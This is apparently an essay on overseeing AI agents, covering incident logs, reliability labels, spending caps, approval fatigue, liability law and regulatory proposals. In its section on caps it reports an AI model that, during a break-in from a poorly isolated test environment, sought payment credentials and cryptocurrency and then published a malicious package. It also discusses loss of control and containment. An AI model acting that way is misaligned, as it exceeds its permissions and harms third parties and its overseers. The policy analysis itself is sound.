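An investigator with full access may still find that the company has deleted the evidence. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start from the possible causes of an incident and work out what a company must keep to tell them apart. They group these causes into system factors, such as the model's training; contextual factors, such as a web page with hidden instructions; and cognitive factors, such as the agent misunderstanding the request.

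They conclude that investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Suppose the Lisbon agent paid €780 because a booking site displayed a price without taxes. The log would show the payment, but an investigator would need a copy of the site's response to see that the price was misleading. To find out whether the agent would do the same when the price included taxes, the investigator would also need the same version of the model. Few deployers can keep that version, so the developer would have to preserve retired models for a while, or at least let investigators run them.

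Keeping records for six months is probably a bigger problem for privacy than for the budget, because the company would be holding six months of its customers' emails, plans and payments in case one of them becomes relevant. A transcript of 100,000 tokens takes up about 0.4 megabytes, so a service with 10 million tasks a day would produce about 4 terabytes of text daily and hold about 730 terabytes after six months. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing that would cost about $15,000 a month, though screenshots would add a good deal.

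Companies also worry that a frank investigation will help the people suing them. American law handles this in aviation by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's crash reports from lawsuits for damages. This makes it easier for airlines and pilots to cooperate, but victims can't use the board's conclusions to win compensation. A law on AI agents could protect the investigators' analysis in the same way while leaving the log available to courts.

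### A label that someone could check

The labels and grades that buyers see today often omit the number of runs, the version or the conditions. A better label for the travel company's agent might look like this, with invented figures:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Trip agent 2.3, with the exact versions of its model and harness |
| Task | Book a flight and a hotel within a stated budget |
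| Conditions | Real booking sites, test payments, vague wording in a third of requests, no human approval |
| Runs | 2,000 different bookings, one run each |
| Failures | 4 (0.2%): three payments over budget and one change to a stranger's booking |
| Range | 0.05% to 0.5% |
| Enforced limits | Can't spend more than €600 without approval, can't read email |
| Tester | An outside laboratory, paid by the developer |
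| Expires | 1 March 2027, or when the model, harness or tools change |

A company with 10,000 similar bookings a month could expect about 20 failures and should plan for 5 to 50. The label also lists harm to strangers separately, which an ordinary buyer might not think to ask about. That figure is much less certain than the total, because one case in 2,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

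At a hypothetical dollar per run, the test costs $2,000, plus about 167 hours of work if a person spends five minutes checking each result. A developer may be able to afford that once, but if the agent is updated every week, each label expires within days and a year of labels costs over $100,000, not counting the checking. Developers would be tempted to treat most updates as too small to require a new test. Expiry dates that reflect every update may therefore be unworkable for agents that change often, but without an expiry date, the label will soon describe a product that no longer exists.

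The developer could also choose easy test conditions or lie, as some app developers seem to have done on privacy labels. To prevent this, someone other than the developer would have to choose the bookings and repeat some of the tests without warning.

Nian and colleagues propose a different kind of label, the Auditability Card, which describes an agent's records instead of its failure rate. The card's first five questions cover the five conditions they set for an audit, and the sixth covers what happens when logs are missing. They fill in an example card for Aegis, their own system for checking tool calls. Aegis does well at recording actions and protecting the records from tampering, but it only partly records who delegated what, and the card lists "No built-in recovery" for missing logs.

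This card would be easier to check than a failure rate because it mostly describes the harness. A tester could make an agent attempt a forbidden payment, have a person approve a smaller one, and then look for both events in the log. If the blocked attempt is missing, the tester knows the card is wrong without having to run the agent 2,000 times. Nian and colleagues want research papers, benchmarks and marketplaces for agent add-ons to require the card. That requirement wouldn't ensure that anyone reads the log. They also don't say how complete a log has to be for a given use, so a buyer would learn what an agent records but not whether that is enough.

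### Limits that work without a reader

A spending cap works even if nobody knows how often the agent fails. If the harness stops the agent from spending more than €600 on a booking, the customer can't lose more than €600 through overspending on it, whether the agent fails once in a million runs or every time. In symbols, if $p$ is the unknown failure rate and $C$ is the cap, the expected loss per run is at most

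$$p \times C \le C,$$

because $p$ can't exceed 1. Testing can only narrow down $p$, and an update to the model may change it. The cap stays the same until someone changes the harness.

An agent that acts often needs a cap on its total spending as well as on each action. If the travel company's agent can issue refunds of up to €600, 10,000 wrong refunds in a day could cost €6 million. A daily cap of €5,000 would stop it after eight €600 refunds. The harness also has to add up related payments, or the agent could get around the €600 limit by paying €780 in two parts.

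A cap on money doesn't limit other kinds of harm. During its break-in, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. Anthropic reports that the model looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy a number. When this failed, it found a free email provider and used that to publish its malicious package.

Narrow permissions close off more routes at once. Anthropic believes none of its break-ins would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, but staff thought they were cut off. A limit in the harness can fail without anyone noticing, so somebody has to test it, for example by trying to load an outside web page from inside the environment before each exercise. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, objects that developers have rushed to lock agents down since the summer while their ability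 to detect a loss of control has lagged behind. This is a good reason to keep logs as well as limits, although a working spending cap holds even when nobody is monitoring the agent.

Some actions are hard to reverse but too useful to forbid, so the harness requires the user to confirm them. This works less well the more often users have to do it. If a user gets 20 approval requests a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, they will see a wrong one about every 50 days, and by then most people will have learned to click "yes" without reading.

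Web browsers have had the same problem. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings and found that Chrome users clicked through 70% of those about insecure connections, compared with 33% for Firefox users. Firefox could remember a user's decision about a site while Chrome asked again, and the researchers thought this might have made Chrome users less attentive. The warnings also looked different, so frequency can't explain the whole gap. Still, the possible effect of repeated warnings is a reason for an agent to ask rarely, and only about actions that are hard or impossible to reverse. A cap also helps, because the agent doesn't need to ask about anything below it.

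An undo option further reduces the number of questions. The travel company could have its agent book refundable fares, or hold each booking for an hour before paying. Refundable fares cost more, and a held fare may sell out. Undo also works only if someone notices the mistake in time, and neither Paulo nor Maria did.

All of these measures make agents slower or less capable, and companies compete on how much their agents can do. A company has more reason to accept that tradeoff if it pays for its agent's mistakes than if customers or strangers do.

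### Liability without an explanation

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused him the discount. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

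The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It didn't need to know why the chatbot had given the wrong answer, and Air Canada hadn't explained how the chatbot worked. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, and the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure it was accurate.

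The same reasoning could help a traveller whose agent promised a refundable fare and bought a non-refundable one. Maria is in a worse position because she never talked to Paulo's agent, so she has no screenshot, and nobody made her a promise that she relied on. The case shows that courts can hold a company responsible without understanding its AI, but only if the victim can prove what the AI did and whose it was.

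The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is meant to help victims who can't prove what went wrong. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If the victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

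The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of personal data, so it would help a great deal if someone's agent deleted years of family photographs. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as an overpriced flight or Maria's lost room. National contract or tort law would have to cover those.

Another gap is that a court can only order a company to disclose evidence it has. A company that kept a detailed log may have to hand over proof of its own mistake, which a company with no records can't be made to do. The rule on technical complexity may still help the victim, but without a duty to keep records, companies have a reason to keep fewer of them.

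A missing log may be strong evidence that the company that should have kept it was at fault, or almost worthless, depending on how often innocent companies lack one. Suppose the log is missing in 10% of disputes in which the company was at fault and 2% of those in which it wasn't. A missing log then makes the odds of fault five times higher. But if most harnesses leave out payment details by default, the figures might be 60% and 50%, and a missing log would raise the odds by only a fifth.

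The better argument is that a company will keep the log if it loses the disputed point whenever the log is missing. Only the company could have kept the log, and it could have done so cheaply. American federal courts are more cautious. When a party loses electronic evidence that it should have preserved for a lawsuit, the court may presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. This rule protects a company that loses a log by accident, but a victim can rarely prove why a log is missing.

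If the law requires a company to record approvals and it has no record of one for an agent's payment, a sensible rule would be for the court to presume that nobody approved the payment, but leave other questions open, including whether the company is liable. The presumption should end when the retention period does, so that companies aren't punished for deleting data on schedule. It should also cover only a few fields, such as the tool, its inputs and the approval. Otherwise companies would protect themselves by storing every customer's full transcripts for years.

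Such a rule still has to name who should have kept the log. The model's developer, the maker of the harness and the travel company may each expect one of the others to keep it. The travel company is the natural choice, because it chose the tools and took the customer's money. It could then require its suppliers by contract to provide the records it needs.

### Transparency first, or the power to stop?

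People who agree that agents need more oversight disagree about what governments should require first. Some would start with disclosure, because it costs little and produces the facts that later rules will need. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing and verifying AI companies puts "the cart before the horse". Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI might escape human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could prove false. If outside experts certify safety by private judgement, nobody else can learn from their evidence or correct their mistakes.

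The redacted METR assessment is an example of what worries Cotra. METR's president, Chris Painter, made a related point in his testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents (2026), saying that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. Events in July also support this view. Anthropic searched its transcripts because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, not because a safety test or regulator had prompted the search.

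But disclosure gives nobody the power to act on bad news. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to create that power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he opposes a general pause but proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

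This plan would add the consequences that California's law lacks. Officials would also have to decide what counts as too risky, using the immature science that Cotra describes. If they rely on tests of finished models, they may act too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face hack happened much earlier in development, so a test shortly before release couldn't have caught it. Apollo is becoming an embedded evaluator and stands to gain from such a rule, but the timing of the hack supports its argument.

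David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). This means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often by making it harder for smaller rivals to compete. The concern is reasonable. If compliance costs every company $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. Anthropic also already has the staff and outside evaluators that the plan would require of its competitors.

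But a company can be right about a danger even when it would benefit from the rule it proposes, so the rule's details matter more than the company's motive. Lawmakers could exempt smaller developers, as California and New York do for their stricter requirements, or charge fees in proportion to revenue. The waiting period would mostly bind the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and give their rivals time to catch up. A requirement to use one of a few approved evaluators would be more suspect, particularly if the largest developers had already booked most of the evaluators' time.
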